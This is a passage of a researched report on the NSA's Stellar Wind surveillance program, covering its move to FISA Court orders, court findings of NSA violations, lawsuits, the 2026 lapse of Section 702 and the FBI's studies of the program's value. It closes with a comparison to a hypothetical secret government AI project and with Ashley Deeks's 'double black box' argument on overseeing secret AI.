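The administration's main argument against publication was that it would warn terrorists and disrupt investigations. Asa Hutchinson, a former Homeland Security official who helped defend Tamm, replied that nobody looking at the overall result would conclude that the story had harmed the country. Al-Qaeda already had good reason to expect American surveillance, and FISA had publicly allowed wiretaps of terrorists since 1978. Someone trying to avoid a wiretap would take the same precautions whether or not a judge had approved it.

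The disclosures revealed the missing court orders, but they also drew attention to how much foreign traffic passed through American switches, which the NSA considered one of the program's greatest advantages. A careful target could have responded by changing email providers. The *Times* said it had left out some details for this reason. There is little public evidence that its article caused specific harm, though the government would probably classify such evidence.

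The same argument arose over Snowden's copy of the draft report. The Week's *3008 Selectors* argued that almost everything in it could be published without damaging national security. That claim is more convincing for the report, a history of a program that had ended years earlier, than for the *Times* article, which described surveillance still under way.

Critics also questioned Tamm's right to decide to disclose the program. Frances Fragos Townsend, who had once led the office where he worked, said the law provided procedures for whistleblowers and called it "incredibly dangerous" for individuals to go to the press instead. Government Executive's *The Story of the Wiretap Whistleblower* (2008) also noted that he had not used those procedures. Tamm knew too little about the program to judge its benefits or the harm disclosure might cause.

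Tamm's defenders replied that the program might otherwise have stayed secret. The procedures for reporting illegal conduct were also less useful than Townsend suggested. POGO, a watchdog group, asked in *More Troubles for Whistleblower Thomas Tamm* how a government lawyer could report such conduct to a superior who had authorized it. The attorney general himself had certified Stellar Wind. Tamm could still have gone to an inspector general, but Drake and the others had done that over a much less sensitive matter, and the FBI later searched their homes.

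The *Times*, not Tamm, made the final decision to publish. It spent more than a year checking the story, hearing the government's objections and choosing what to leave out. This was a safeguard against reckless disclosure, but the editors were unelected, as Tamm was, and for part of that time they relied on false assurances from officials. According to Risen, the delay later persuaded Snowden not to take his documents to the *Times*.

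## The move to court orders and statute, and the position in 2026

After the revolt of March 2004, the government had no authority to collect internet metadata in bulk, so it asked the FISA Court for permission to resume. Over the next two and a half years, it moved the rest of Stellar Wind under the court's authority too. By January 2007, four FISA Court orders covered all the collection, according to the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI. Congress then changed the law so that the NSA no longer needed a judge to approve each foreign target.

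| What the NSA collected | First court order | Legal basis | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet metadata | July 14, 2004 | FISA's rules on devices that record dialing information | The NSA ended bulk collection in December 2011 |
| Telephone metadata | May 24, 2006 | Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, on business records | Congress ended bulk collection in November 2015 |
| Calls and emails | January 10, 2007 (two orders) | FISA's ordinary wiretap rules, read broadly | Moved to the Protect America Act in 2007 and Section 702 in 2008 |

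### How bulk records became "relevant"

FISA does not require probable cause for a pen register, a device that records dialing information. The government only has to certify that the information is likely to be relevant to an investigation of international terrorism. A typical order covers one suspect's phone.

On July 14, 2004, Judge Kollar-Kotelly ruled that the same provision let the NSA copy the addressing information of all messages on selected data links. In her opinion, which the government released in 2013, she accepted that the NSA could not know in advance which accounts terrorists would use. Once analysts identified an account, they would want to know whom its user had contacted in the past, which they could learn only if someone had kept the records. On this reasoning, the whole collection was relevant because the NSA needed everyone's records to find the few that mattered.

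She recognized that almost all the records would belong to people with no connection to terrorism, so she allowed analysts to start a search only from an address that they had reasonable, fact-based grounds to link to a terrorist group named in the order.

The weakness of this argument is that it is hard to think of a record it would not cover. If two friends in Ohio email each other about a fishing trip, the record of those emails is "relevant" because it belongs to a set that may someday help with a search. "Relevant" then does not limit what the government collects, and people's privacy depends entirely on the rules for searching. Bush's redefinition of "acquired" had much the same effect four months earlier, but now a judge set the search rules.

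The collection of telephone records also moved to a court order in 2006, partly because one of the companies supplying them preferred it. According to the NSA inspector general's leaked draft report, the company no longer wanted to hand over its records voluntarily after *The New York Times* exposed the program. The government used Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI obtain "any tangible things" from a business. Congress had amended the section in March 2006 to require reasonable grounds to believe that the items were relevant to an authorized investigation. Two months later, Judge Malcolm Howard approved the bulk collection of telephone records under the amended section.

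Howard did not write an opinion explaining why the statute allowed this. Judge Claire Eagan wrote the court's first full explanation in August 2013, after Snowden had disclosed the collection. For seven years, almost nobody outside the government knew how the government interpreted Section 215, even though the text of the statute was public.

The government's best analogy was the grand jury subpoena. Courts let prosecutors demand a company's entire hard drive, even though most of the files on it have nothing to do with the case. But such a subpoena concerns a particular investigation and usually a particular company and period. The telephone orders covered nearly everyone's calls, and the court renewed them about every 90 days with no foreseeable end.

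### Two judges and two readings of FISA

Intercepting calls and emails was harder to fit into FISA because a judge had to approve each "facility" under surveillance, which normally meant one phone line or email account. For foreign targets, the government argued that a facility could also be a switch or cable carrying international traffic, since al-Qaeda's communications surely passed through it. Under this reading, the judge would approve surveillance of the switch or cable, and NSA staff would decide which numbers met the probable cause standard and report them to the court afterwards.

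Howard accepted this on January 10, 2007, and approved a separate order for targets in the United States. When the foreign order came up for renewal, a different judge, Roger Vinson, rejected the theory on April 3. He ruled that FISA required a judge to decide on each number and address, and that the government should ask Congress if it wanted a different system. He later approved a narrower arrangement. According to the leaked NSA draft, the number of foreign targets fell from about 11,000 under the January order to about 3,000 under the order of May 31.

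Vinson's ruling is the clearest sign that judicial review could restrain the program. It also suggests that the January order was legally weak, since the second judge to consider the order's central argument found that the statute did not support it.

The administration took Vinson's advice. In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, which removed surveillance directed at people reasonably believed to be abroad from FISA's definition of "electronic surveillance". The attorney general and the director of national intelligence could approve such surveillance for up to a year at a time, even if the NSA intercepted the calls inside the United States and the other person on the line was also in the country. The FISA Court reviewed only the general procedures for making sure that targets were abroad. Nearly six years earlier, the House intelligence committee had asked the NSA to help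 draft a broadly similar amendment.

The temporary Protect America Act expired in February 2008. The FISA Amendments Act replaced it that July with Section 702, which is still the basis of the surveillance. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the categories of foreign intelligence they want. The court reviews the certifications, along with the rules for choosing targets and handling Americans' information, but does not approve individual targets.

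The NSA may not use Section 702 to target anyone in the United States or any American abroad, which makes it narrower than Stellar Wind in that respect. But it is much broader in another, because targets need no link to terrorism as long as the government expects to obtain foreign intelligence from them. Stellar Wind targeted about 34,600 foreign numbers and addresses in more than five years. Section 702 now has nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to an NPR report, KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The two counts use different units, but the surveillance has clearly grown a great deal since it became legal.

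The 2008 Act also protected the companies that had helped with Stellar Wind. A court had to dismiss a lawsuit against a company if the attorney general certified that the company had received a written request stating that the president had authorized the activity and that someone had determined it to be lawful. The letters the NSA had sent the companies since October 2001 counted as such requests. The Act did not require the determination to come from the attorney general. This mattered because the letters for one period relied on the White House counsel instead, as the Senate intelligence committee had reported in 2007. In that period, in 2004, Gonzales had certified the program in place of the Justice Department.

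### The violations the FISA Court found

Under court supervision, the government had to tell a judge when it broke the rules, which it had not had to do under Stellar Wind. It soon reported that the NSA had violated Kollar-Kotelly's July 2004 order, and the court demanded a sworn declaration from Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense. According to the inspectors general, he had to explain the unauthorized collection, what had happened to the data and how the NSA would prevent a repeat.

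Much larger problems went unnoticed for years. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been comparing each day's incoming telephone records with an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met the required standard of suspicion. The NSA had built the alert system for Stellar Wind and kept using it when the court took charge in 2006, so the violation had been going on since the court's supervision began.

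The NSA said some of its staff had thought the standard applied only to records already in the archive. Judge Reggie Walton replied that this reading of his court's orders "strains credulity". The NSA also admitted that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. In an order of March 2, 2009, Walton concluded that the NSA had broken the rules so often that this part of the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". For the next six months, the agency needed the court's approval for each number it wanted to search, except in an emergency.

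The internet metadata program was worse. In an opinion probably from July 2010 (the date is still redacted), Judge John Bates found that since the program's early days, the NSA had continuously collected more than the court allowed. Almost every record contained some type of information that the orders did not cover. NSA lawyers had done spot checks all along without noticing the overcollection. The government was asking to restart the program after a break and to collect 11 to 24 times as many records as before.

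Bates granted most of this request despite the NSA's record. But he refused to let the agency use some of the data it had collected without authority, noting that FISA made it a crime for officials to use information from surveillance they knew was unauthorized. The NSA shut down the program in December 2011, saying it no longer justified the resources.

In October 2011, Bates ruled on part of the Section 702 collection, which had been picking up tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. He noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection program.

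These rulings suggest that court approval gave the NSA a reason to look for its mistakes and gave someone outside the executive branch the power to respond to them. Walton's restrictions were far stricter than anything the agency had faced under the presidential orders. But the judges had no staff inside the NSA, so they learned about each problem only when the government noticed and reported it. The delays of more than two years for the telephone records, and about five for the internet records, suggest that the government was not looking very hard. The court also let the collection continue each time.

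### Why lawsuits rarely reached the merits

Two doctrines kept ordinary courts from deciding whether the surveillance was legal. A plaintiff must have "standing", meaning that the conduct has harmed them or is about to. The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would damage national security, even if the plaintiff cannot win without it. Someone who suspected that the NSA had recorded their calls therefore had to prove it, but the government could withhold the secret evidence they needed.

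In *ACLU v. NSA*, journalists, scholars and lawyers who regularly spoke to people in the Middle East sued over the warrantless interception. Judge Anna Diggs Taylor ruled in August 2006 that it was illegal and unconstitutional. An appeals court threw out her decision two to one in July 2007 because the plaintiffs could not show that the NSA had listened to them. The dissenting judge thought that they had standing and that the program had violated FISA.

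The Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity in Oregon, seemed to have the missing proof. In 2004 the Treasury Department accidentally gave its lawyers a secret document that apparently showed the NSA had intercepted their calls. An appeals court ruled in 2007 that they could not use the document, or even their memory of it. The lawyers rebuilt their case from public statements, and in March 2010 Judge Vaughn Walker ruled that the government had wiretapped them without a warrant. He awarded two of the lawyers $20,400 each. The appeals court reversed his decision in 2012, ruling that Congress had never agreed to let people sue the government itself for damages under that part of FISA.

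In 2006 Walker refused to dismiss the lawsuit that used Mark Klein's documents against AT&T, but in 2009 he had to dismiss it, together with dozens of similar cases, because of the new immunity for companies. By then EFF had sued the government instead, in *Jewel v. NSA*. That case lasted almost fourteen years. A judge dismissed it in 2019, finding that the plaintiffs could not prove standing without state secrets, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

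The Supreme Court applied the same logic to Section 702 in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* in February 2013. It ruled by five votes to four that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not challenge the law merely because the NSA was likely to intercept their communications with foreign contacts. They had to show that interception was "certainly impending". The government had assured the justices that criminal defendants could challenge the law, because prosecutors would tell them when evidence came from Section 702. The Justice Department had not been telling them, and began doing so only in October 2013.

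The cases decided on the merits usually involved someone who knew for certain about the surveillance. Yahoo knew because the government had ordered it to help under the Protect America Act. It objected, and in August 2008 a special appeals court that reviews FISA Court decisions upheld the surveillance. The public did not learn that the company was Yahoo until 2013. Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn man who had pleaded guilty to a terrorism charge, eventually learned of the surveillance through a notice about Section 702. In December 2024, a federal judge ruled in his case that the FBI had needed a warrant to search the stored messages for his name, but she did not exclude the evidence.

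### The end of bulk telephone collection

In June 2013 The Guardian published a FISA Court order, leaked by Snowden, that required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over all its customers' calling records. The ACLU was one of those customers, so it could now prove that the government had its records. The activist Larry Klayman also sued, but an appeals court ruled that he had not shown enough evidence that the government had his records, because he was a customer of a different Verizon company.

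The ACLU's case produced the first appeals ruling on the government's theory of relevance. In May 2015 the federal appeals court in New York held that Section 215 "cannot bear the weight" the government had placed on it. The court said an investigation had to be more specific than counterterrorism in general. The judges also rejected the government's argument that Congress had accepted its reading by renewing Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. They reasoned that Congress cannot approve an interpretation that many of its members and the public do not know about. The government's argument had some support, since it had prepared classified papers for members before both votes, but in 2011 the House intelligence committee did not pass that year's paper on to the rest of the House.

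On June 2, 2015, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under Section 215 and the pen register provision. Phone companies would keep the telephone records, and the NSA could get a court order for the contacts of a suspicious number, up to two hops away. The Act also required the government to review the FISA Court's significant opinions for release, and created a role for outside advisers to the court. The FISA Court disagreed with the New York ruling and let bulk collection continue during the transition. The collection ended on November 29, 2015.

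Even under the narrower system, companies sent the NSA some records it had no right to have. In 2018 the agency announced that it was therefore deleting all the records it had received under that system since 2015. It stopped using the system early in 2019, and the legal authority expired in March 2020.

Six months later, in *United States v. Moalin*, a second appeals court ruled that the old bulk program had violated FISA and said it might also have been unconstitutional. The court still upheld the convictions of the four defendants, who had sent money to a Somali terrorist group, because the records had not tainted the evidence at trial. The ruling came fourteen years after the collection gained court approval and almost five years after it stopped.

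### Section 702 after its lapse

The main controversy over Section 702 is now about Americans' communications. If a target in Pakistan emails someone in Ohio, the government stores the message, and the FBI can later search its stored data for the Ohio resident's name without a warrant. The FBI has admitted misusing such searches, including to look for people arrested at protests in 2020 and suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol (Perez and Lyngaas (2026), in *Classified hearing erupted in frustration*). When Congress renewed the law for two years in 2024, it required more approvals and records for these searches but not a warrant.

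On March 17, 2026, the FISA Court approved another year of collection but objected to some of the search tools. The ruling is still secret, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* summarizes what Wired and The New York Times have reported about it. Analysts could apparently open the results of a search on a foreign target and filter them to show only messages with one American. The court considered this a search of that American, so the approvals, justifications and records required since 2024 applied.

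This undermines the administration's main evidence that the FBI now follows the rules. Eight days after the ruling, an official fact sheet put the FBI's compliance rate for searches of Americans at 98.9 percent. But the government did not log the filtered searches as searches, so auditors did not check them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a commentary critical of the program. If so, the rate may be accurate for the searches the FBI counted, but it leaves out the ones that worried the court.

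Federal law gave the government 180 days, until September 13, to declassify the ruling or publish a summary, but it did neither. On October 26, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff wrote to the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, calling this illegal and asking for a written explanation by November 6. They suspected that the administration wanted Congress to renew Section 702 before anyone could read the ruling. The Justice Department is reportedly appealing the ruling, which might explain some reluctance to publish it, but the deadline still applied.

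Meanwhile the statute had expired. It was due to end on April 20, but the House could not agree on a long renewal, so Congress passed two short extensions instead. On April 30, Wyden offered to accept a short extension if the government declassified the ruling, but Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate intelligence committee, objected, according to Demand Progress' *Wyden to Force Declassification of Secret Court Opinion on FISA “Serious Abuses”* (2026).

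In June President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had supported Section 702 then opposed renewing it as long as he held the post. On June 11 the House rejected another extension by 218 votes to 198 (Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026)). The law lapsed at the end of June 12.

The surveillance continued under a clause, quoted in *Stop the FISA Fearmongering and Allow Fair Votes on Reforms* (Laperruque, 2026), that keeps any existing "order, authorization, or directive" under Section 702 in effect until it expires. The approvals from March 2026 therefore let the NSA continue until March 17, 2027. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House intelligence committee, warned that no court had tested this legal theory, and Republican chair Rick Crawford wondered whether the companies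 would still feel protected from lawsuits.

So far the fears have not come true. The Banner and Backbone newsletter article *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in July, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. It also reports his warning that companies might refuse to cooperate later.

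The fight over renewing Section 702 moved to the weeks after the November elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers. Himes wanted to renew the law before the new Congress met in January because he expected that Congress to pass "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

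Supporters hoped to attach the renewal of Section 702 to the annual defense bill or another bill that Congress had to pass, which would probably prevent a separate vote on warrants. But in early December the renewal was still unsettled. The defense bill was itself in trouble, and Congress still had to agree on government funding before a December 11 deadline (Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026)).

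Some of the secrecy resembles that of the Stellar Wind years. Wyden (2026) said in a spring press release that the government still relied on a secret interpretation of Section 702 that affected Americans' privacy. He also said that it had used what he called a loophole to more than quadruple its collection under the business records powers that expired in 2020. The public cannot check the first claim, just as it could not check his warnings about Section 215 before 2013.

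But Congress can now argue about a law that anyone can read, and about a ruling whose date, general subject and publication deadline are known. Wyden and Schiff could also publish their letter, while Senator Rockefeller had to keep his 2003 letter about Stellar Wind secret. The same day Wyden and Schiff wrote, 23 civil liberties groups urged congressional leaders not to renew Section 702 until the government released the ruling.

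## What the program achieved and what secrecy cost it

In March 2009, Judge Walton found that the NSA had been breaking the rules on telephone records, but he let it keep collecting them. According to the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI, he wrote that stopping "would not be prudent", partly because the government had repeatedly told the court that the collection was vital to national security. Officials had made similar claims about Stellar Wind, as when Cheney accused Comey in 2004 of risking thousands of lives. The FBI did not test such claims statistically until January 2006, more than four years after the program began.

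### The FBI's attempts to measure the leads

Valerie Caproni, the FBI's general counsel, first tried to judge the program's value in early 2004. Two managers, relying on anecdotes, told her that agents found the leads from telephone metadata the most useful. Until October 2004, headquarters did not require field offices to report what became of the leads, so she had little to measure, and her inquiry produced no written assessment.

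She tried again after *The New York Times* exposed the program. Hayden had publicly called it valuable, and she wanted Mueller to be able to name investigations it had helped. Mueller could testify only about the interception of calls and emails, so she looked only at leads from those intercepts. She found "a couple" that had contributed to investigations. The FBI already had FISA wiretaps on many of the same targets.

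The bureau then carried out two statistical studies in early 2006:

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Leads examined | A random sample of phone numbers and email addresses | Every email address the NSA had found through metadata |
| When the NSA sent them | October 2001 to December 2005 | August 2004 to January 2006 |
| Reason for the study | Briefings and testimony to Congress | A request from the FISA Court |
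| Share that made a "significant contribution" | 1.2 percent | None |

In both studies, a lead counted as significant only if it helped the FBI identify a terrorist, deport a suspected terrorist or develop an informant who could report on terrorists, not if it merely led the FBI to open an investigation.

The first study took one week. About 30 analysts searched the FBI's electronic files to find out what had happened to each lead in the sample. If an analyst thought a lead was significant, a second analyst who knew about the program checked it, and then the head of the unit did. The size of the sample remains redacted, so outsiders cannot calculate the margin of error.

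The figure of 1.2 percent may be too low. Headquarters thought 28 percent of the sampled leads looked unimportant and never sent them to field offices, and field offices had reported no results for another 22 percent. The study counted all of these as not significant. Among the remaining half of the leads, about 2.4 percent were significant. The FBI considered asking the field offices about the missing results but decided against it for fear that the questions would expose the program.

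The figure also overstates how many new suspects the program found. Several of the significant leads were about people the FBI was already investigating, and in one case the field office already had the information.

The second study covered only leads from email metadata. Many of the related investigations were still open, and the FBI had sent out some of the leads only recently. The periods covered by the two studies also overlap, so the studies do not show that the program worked until 2004 and then stopped working. Two accounts from 2015 are misleading on these points. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the second study covered the wiretapping part of the program and that the first covered only 2001 to 2004. emptywheel's *Stellar Wind IG Report, Working Thread* says that the FBI had "zero results from Stellar Wind" in the later period.

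Neither study compared the NSA's leads with leads from other sources, so it is unclear whether 1.2 percent was a good rate. It would look good if one public tip in a thousand led to a terrorist, but not if one in fifty did. Any search for something as rare as a terrorist will produce mostly false alarms, and Mueller told the inspectors general that a low success rate was not enough reason to dismiss a program. He compared agents' frustration with the NSA's leads to their frustration with the thousands of tips that came in after September 11, including calls from the public.

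The first study drew no conclusion about whether the program was worthwhile, but the FBI's leaders decided, based partly on it, that Stellar Wind was "of value". Mueller and his deputy, John Pistole, told Congress so in 2006, and in May of that year the FBI gave the Senate intelligence committee a copy of the study.

### The cases officials cited

Officials from every agency tended to cite the same handful of successes. The Justice Department's inspector general examined five of them. The government has redacted the names and most of the details, but the remaining text shows that the program's contribution varied widely.

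In one case, the FBI had not been told that a suspect had returned to the United States, and it used Stellar Wind information to find him and put him under surveillance. This looks like a success, although an FBI analyst who summarized the case thought the bureau would probably have worked it out eventually.

Another case began with leads to people who had been in contact with a suspicious number or address. The FBI investigated these people and concluded that most had no involvement in terrorism. One lead prompted a field office to start emergency FISA surveillance and interview a person several times, but the office found no link to a terrorist group.

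The weakest example was one that the NSA had recommended the FBI cite. In its briefing materials, the FBI called the NSA's lead "instrumental" in opening a full investigation. But the FBI's own Counterterrorism Division told the inspector general, when he asked, that the program's reporting had played no part. He concluded that it may have played some indirect role.

He concluded that the program had value in some investigations but "generally played a limited role" in the FBI's counterterrorism work. He based this on interviews, documents and the two studies, and acknowledged that people he had not interviewed might have had different experiences.

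The CIA had even less evidence. It had no procedure for assessing the program and did not routinely record whether a report had contributed to a successful operation, so its inspector general could not draw any conclusion about how useful the program was overall. Yet in March 2004, during the dispute over renewal, CIA officials gave three briefings at the White House that included examples of the program's successes. In May 2006 the deputy director of a CIA unit, whose name the government has redacted, told the Senate intelligence committee that the program's reports were rarely the sole basis for a success but often played a supporting role.

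Analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center, which drafted the later threat memoranda, called the program useful but no more valuable than their other sources. They could not recall a specific case in which it had given them intelligence they could act on, though they remembered people regularly discussing its benefits in meetings.

### Whether finding nothing was a success

Hayden and other senior officials believed the program had filled a gap, because FISA made it too slow to collect calls and emails between terrorists abroad and people in the United States. Hayden did not think the program's value depended mainly on cases. He told the inspectors general that covering these calls and emails gave him confidence that there were "not additional terrorist cells in the United States." He acknowledged that the enemy may have been less embedded in the country than officials had feared, but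 said Stellar Wind had helped establish this.

This is a reasonable benefit to claim, because a government that learns a threat is smaller than it feared can move people and money elsewhere. But how reassuring a failed search is depends on how likely it was to find a real threat.

Suppose officials think there is a 50 percent chance that hidden cells exist. If the program would detect them 60 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 29 percent. If it would detect them only 10 percent of the time, finding nothing offers little reassurance, because the chance falls only to about 47 percent.

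This detection rate can't be calculated from the FBI's studies because they counted the program's useful leads, not the terrorists it had missed. One way to estimate it would have been to take terrorists the FBI had found by other means and check how many of their phone numbers the NSA had already reported.

At his Senate confirmation hearing in May 2006, Hayden said that if the program had existed before September 11, it would almost certainly have identified and located two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. Even if he was right, he was speaking after the hijackers had been identified. Before the attacks, the two men's phone numbers would have reached the FBI among many others, and agents would have had to recognize that these leads mattered.

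In a document for a 2007 briefing by Pistole, the FBI argued that officials should also count plots that "never formed" because investigations had a disruptive effect. Investigations probably do deter some people. But this argument is even harder to test, because officials who count such plots can treat both a discovered plot and the absence of one as evidence that the program works.

### How secrecy lowered the value

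The FBI agents who received the leads often did not learn how many calls there had been, how long they had lasted or who else used the foreign phone. In Seattle, agents interviewed several people who had received calls from suspicious foreign numbers. The callers, often relatives, had no phone at home and used a prepaid service at a local store. The NSA may have been right that a terrorist used the same number, but many of the store's other customers used it too.

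The agents' supervisors could not easily give such leads low priority, because headquarters required action on about half of those it sent to the Detroit and Seattle offices. One supervisor complained that headquarters had made the field offices "insurance carriers", responsible for checking everything in case one lead proved important. None of the agents interviewed remembered opening an investigation as a result of assessing one of these leads.

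Hayden thought the FBI had misunderstood the NSA's leads. He said they were only "narrow threads" meant to add to the bureau's knowledge, but that the FBI treated them as "something certain". The NSA sent fewer leads once it realized it was overwhelming the bureau. Field offices gave it little feedback beyond, in one FBI manager's paraphrase, "You're sending us garbage", though the NSA needed to know what agents had found to decide whether to keep analyzing a foreign contact.

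Some FBI officials thought wider access to the program would have helped. A former section chief proposed giving access to the head of every field office so that they could make informed decisions about the leads. This would have added a few dozen people, and hundreds at the FBI eventually had access.

At the CIA, the people who could have used the reports often could not see them. Senior managers made up a disproportionate share of those with access at the start, and officials told the inspector general that too few working analysts had been given access. Those who had it received no formal training beyond the first briefing. They were also busy, and many preferred quicker and easier sources. The inspector general thought a manager with clear responsibility for the CIA's part in the program might have reduced these problems.

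The NSA had no system for tracking results either. It began a formal effort to measure its counterterrorism work in July 2007, after Stellar Wind had ended, and by that fall the effort was struggling.

Secrecy explains only some of the weak results. Most leads concerned numbers one or two steps away from a suspect's, and more background could not have made a lead about an innocent contact useful. Agents disliked the ban on using the leads in court, but none could name a case it had harmed. Fuller information would mainly have helped them dismiss bad leads faster and spend more time on good ones.

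That would also have mattered to the people they investigated, because the FBI's records of these checks could include someone's workplace, foreign travel and family members. The FBI's threat assessments grew out of the need to handle Stellar Wind leads, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The bureau still uses a version of them, now called assessments. *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found recurring kinds of noncompliance and called for stronger oversight of how the FBI opens and conducts assessments.

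### What outsiders found in the later programs

The telephone collection that the FISA Court took over in 2006 got a much more thorough review after Snowden disclosed it. In December 2013, a group appointed by President Obama concluded that the collection "was not essential to preventing attacks", as quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of the program. The following month, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, published its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014).

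The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board received classified briefings and documents, and examined particular investigations in which the NSA had used the records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made "a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation", according to beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report on NSA Massive Metadata*. The board recommended ending the collection. Two of its five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, published dissents, which Free Government Information lists alongside the report.

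The board's finding does not contradict the 1.2 percent figure, because the board and the FBI used different tests. The FBI would have counted a lead as significant if it helped agents recruit an informant, but the board would have counted it only if it changed how an investigation turned out. The board's finding also covers only telephone records, not the content of the calls and emails the NSA intercepted.

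The narrower system that replaced bulk collection in 2015 is the only one of these programs for which both cost and yield are public. According to a 2020 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, it cost more than $100 million over three years and led to only 15 intelligence reports, or nearly $7 million per report. The FBI told the board that only two of the 15 had given it information it did not already have. The board also described data errors that recurred after the NSA tried to fix them.

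The system was narrower than bulk collection but still large. The NSA received 151 million call records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, including duplicates and calls from marketing numbers. PCLOB reported that the 2018 records involved more than 19 million phone numbers. The low yield was partly due to changes in technology since the first version of the program, so it is weak evidence about how useful phone records were in 2001.

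Stellar Wind may still have been worth running. Preventing one major attack would have justified its financial cost, and the redactions leave open the possibility that it did. Keith Alexander, Hayden's successor at the NSA, said that one set of the program's reports had "probably saved more lives" than any other, but the subject of those reports remains secret.

For more than four years, the officials who renewed the program claimed it was necessary without measuring its results. The FBI's main study needed about 30 analysts for a week. If field offices had been required to report what they found, the bureau could have done a similar study in 2002 and repeated it regularly, giving the president evidence to consider at each renewal. The bureau did its first study only after a newspaper had exposed the program and Congress had begun to ask what the program had achieved.

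## Where a secret AI project would resemble this case and where it would differ

Stellar Wind ran for years before anyone outside its access list could check officials' claims about it. A secret government project to build advanced AI could escape scrutiny in much the same way, though some differences would make it easier to oversee and others harder. As far as the news coverage of autumn 2026 shows, nobody had publicly confirmed such a project, so for now the comparison is with a hypothetical one. The lack of confirmation is weak evidence that none exists, since Stellar Wind stayed out of the newspapers for more than four years.

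### What is publicly known in late 2026

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The government would give private companies large contracts to develop AI that matches people at all intellectual work.

People were still arguing about government control two years later. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rejected such calls in advance, noting that every major technological revolution produces them. Gibbons, in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), objected to the nuclear comparison itself, which she thinks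 is misdirecting AI policy.

The federal government has a large AI program, the Genesis Mission, which it announced openly. The program dates from November 2025 and brings 15 agencies together with companies, universities and the national laboratories to apply AI to science, according to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*.

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. It is a policy task force, and nothing in the public descriptions of it involves building AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). At a meeting on October 15, it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to finish its work. It also commissioned a report on AI risks but discussed no new laws or rules (Stan,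 *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

The charter reportedly covers civil liberties and whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches to the government. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that Congress had not authorized the task force (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). On November 5 the Justice Department added its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organizations and fraud (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*).

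Much of what the government does with AI built by companies is already secret. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in June 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, on classified government networks. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) reports that by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. Some of what the public knows about these relationships comes from a lawsuit The Intercept filed to get the contract records (Biddle 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

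In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies had joined the government's voluntary testing program (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The White House was also working with companies on safety measures that it kept secret, while lawmakers criticized the White House's "ad-hoc" approach (Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

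### The double black box

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks made the best-known argument about how secrecy and AI interact. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay on her book, she describes national security decisions as one black box, because classification hides them from the public, Congress has few expert staff, and courts usually defer to the president. An AI system is a second black box, because its users and even its programmers generally cannot see why it reached a particular result. When an agency uses AI in secret, outsiders cannot see the decision, and the officials who made it may not fully understand it either.

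Deeks thinks secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink, though she does not assume that officials act in bad faith. She also thinks AI makes each part of an overseer's job harder: telling whether an action was legal, whether the advice behind it was good, and who was responsible for a mistake.

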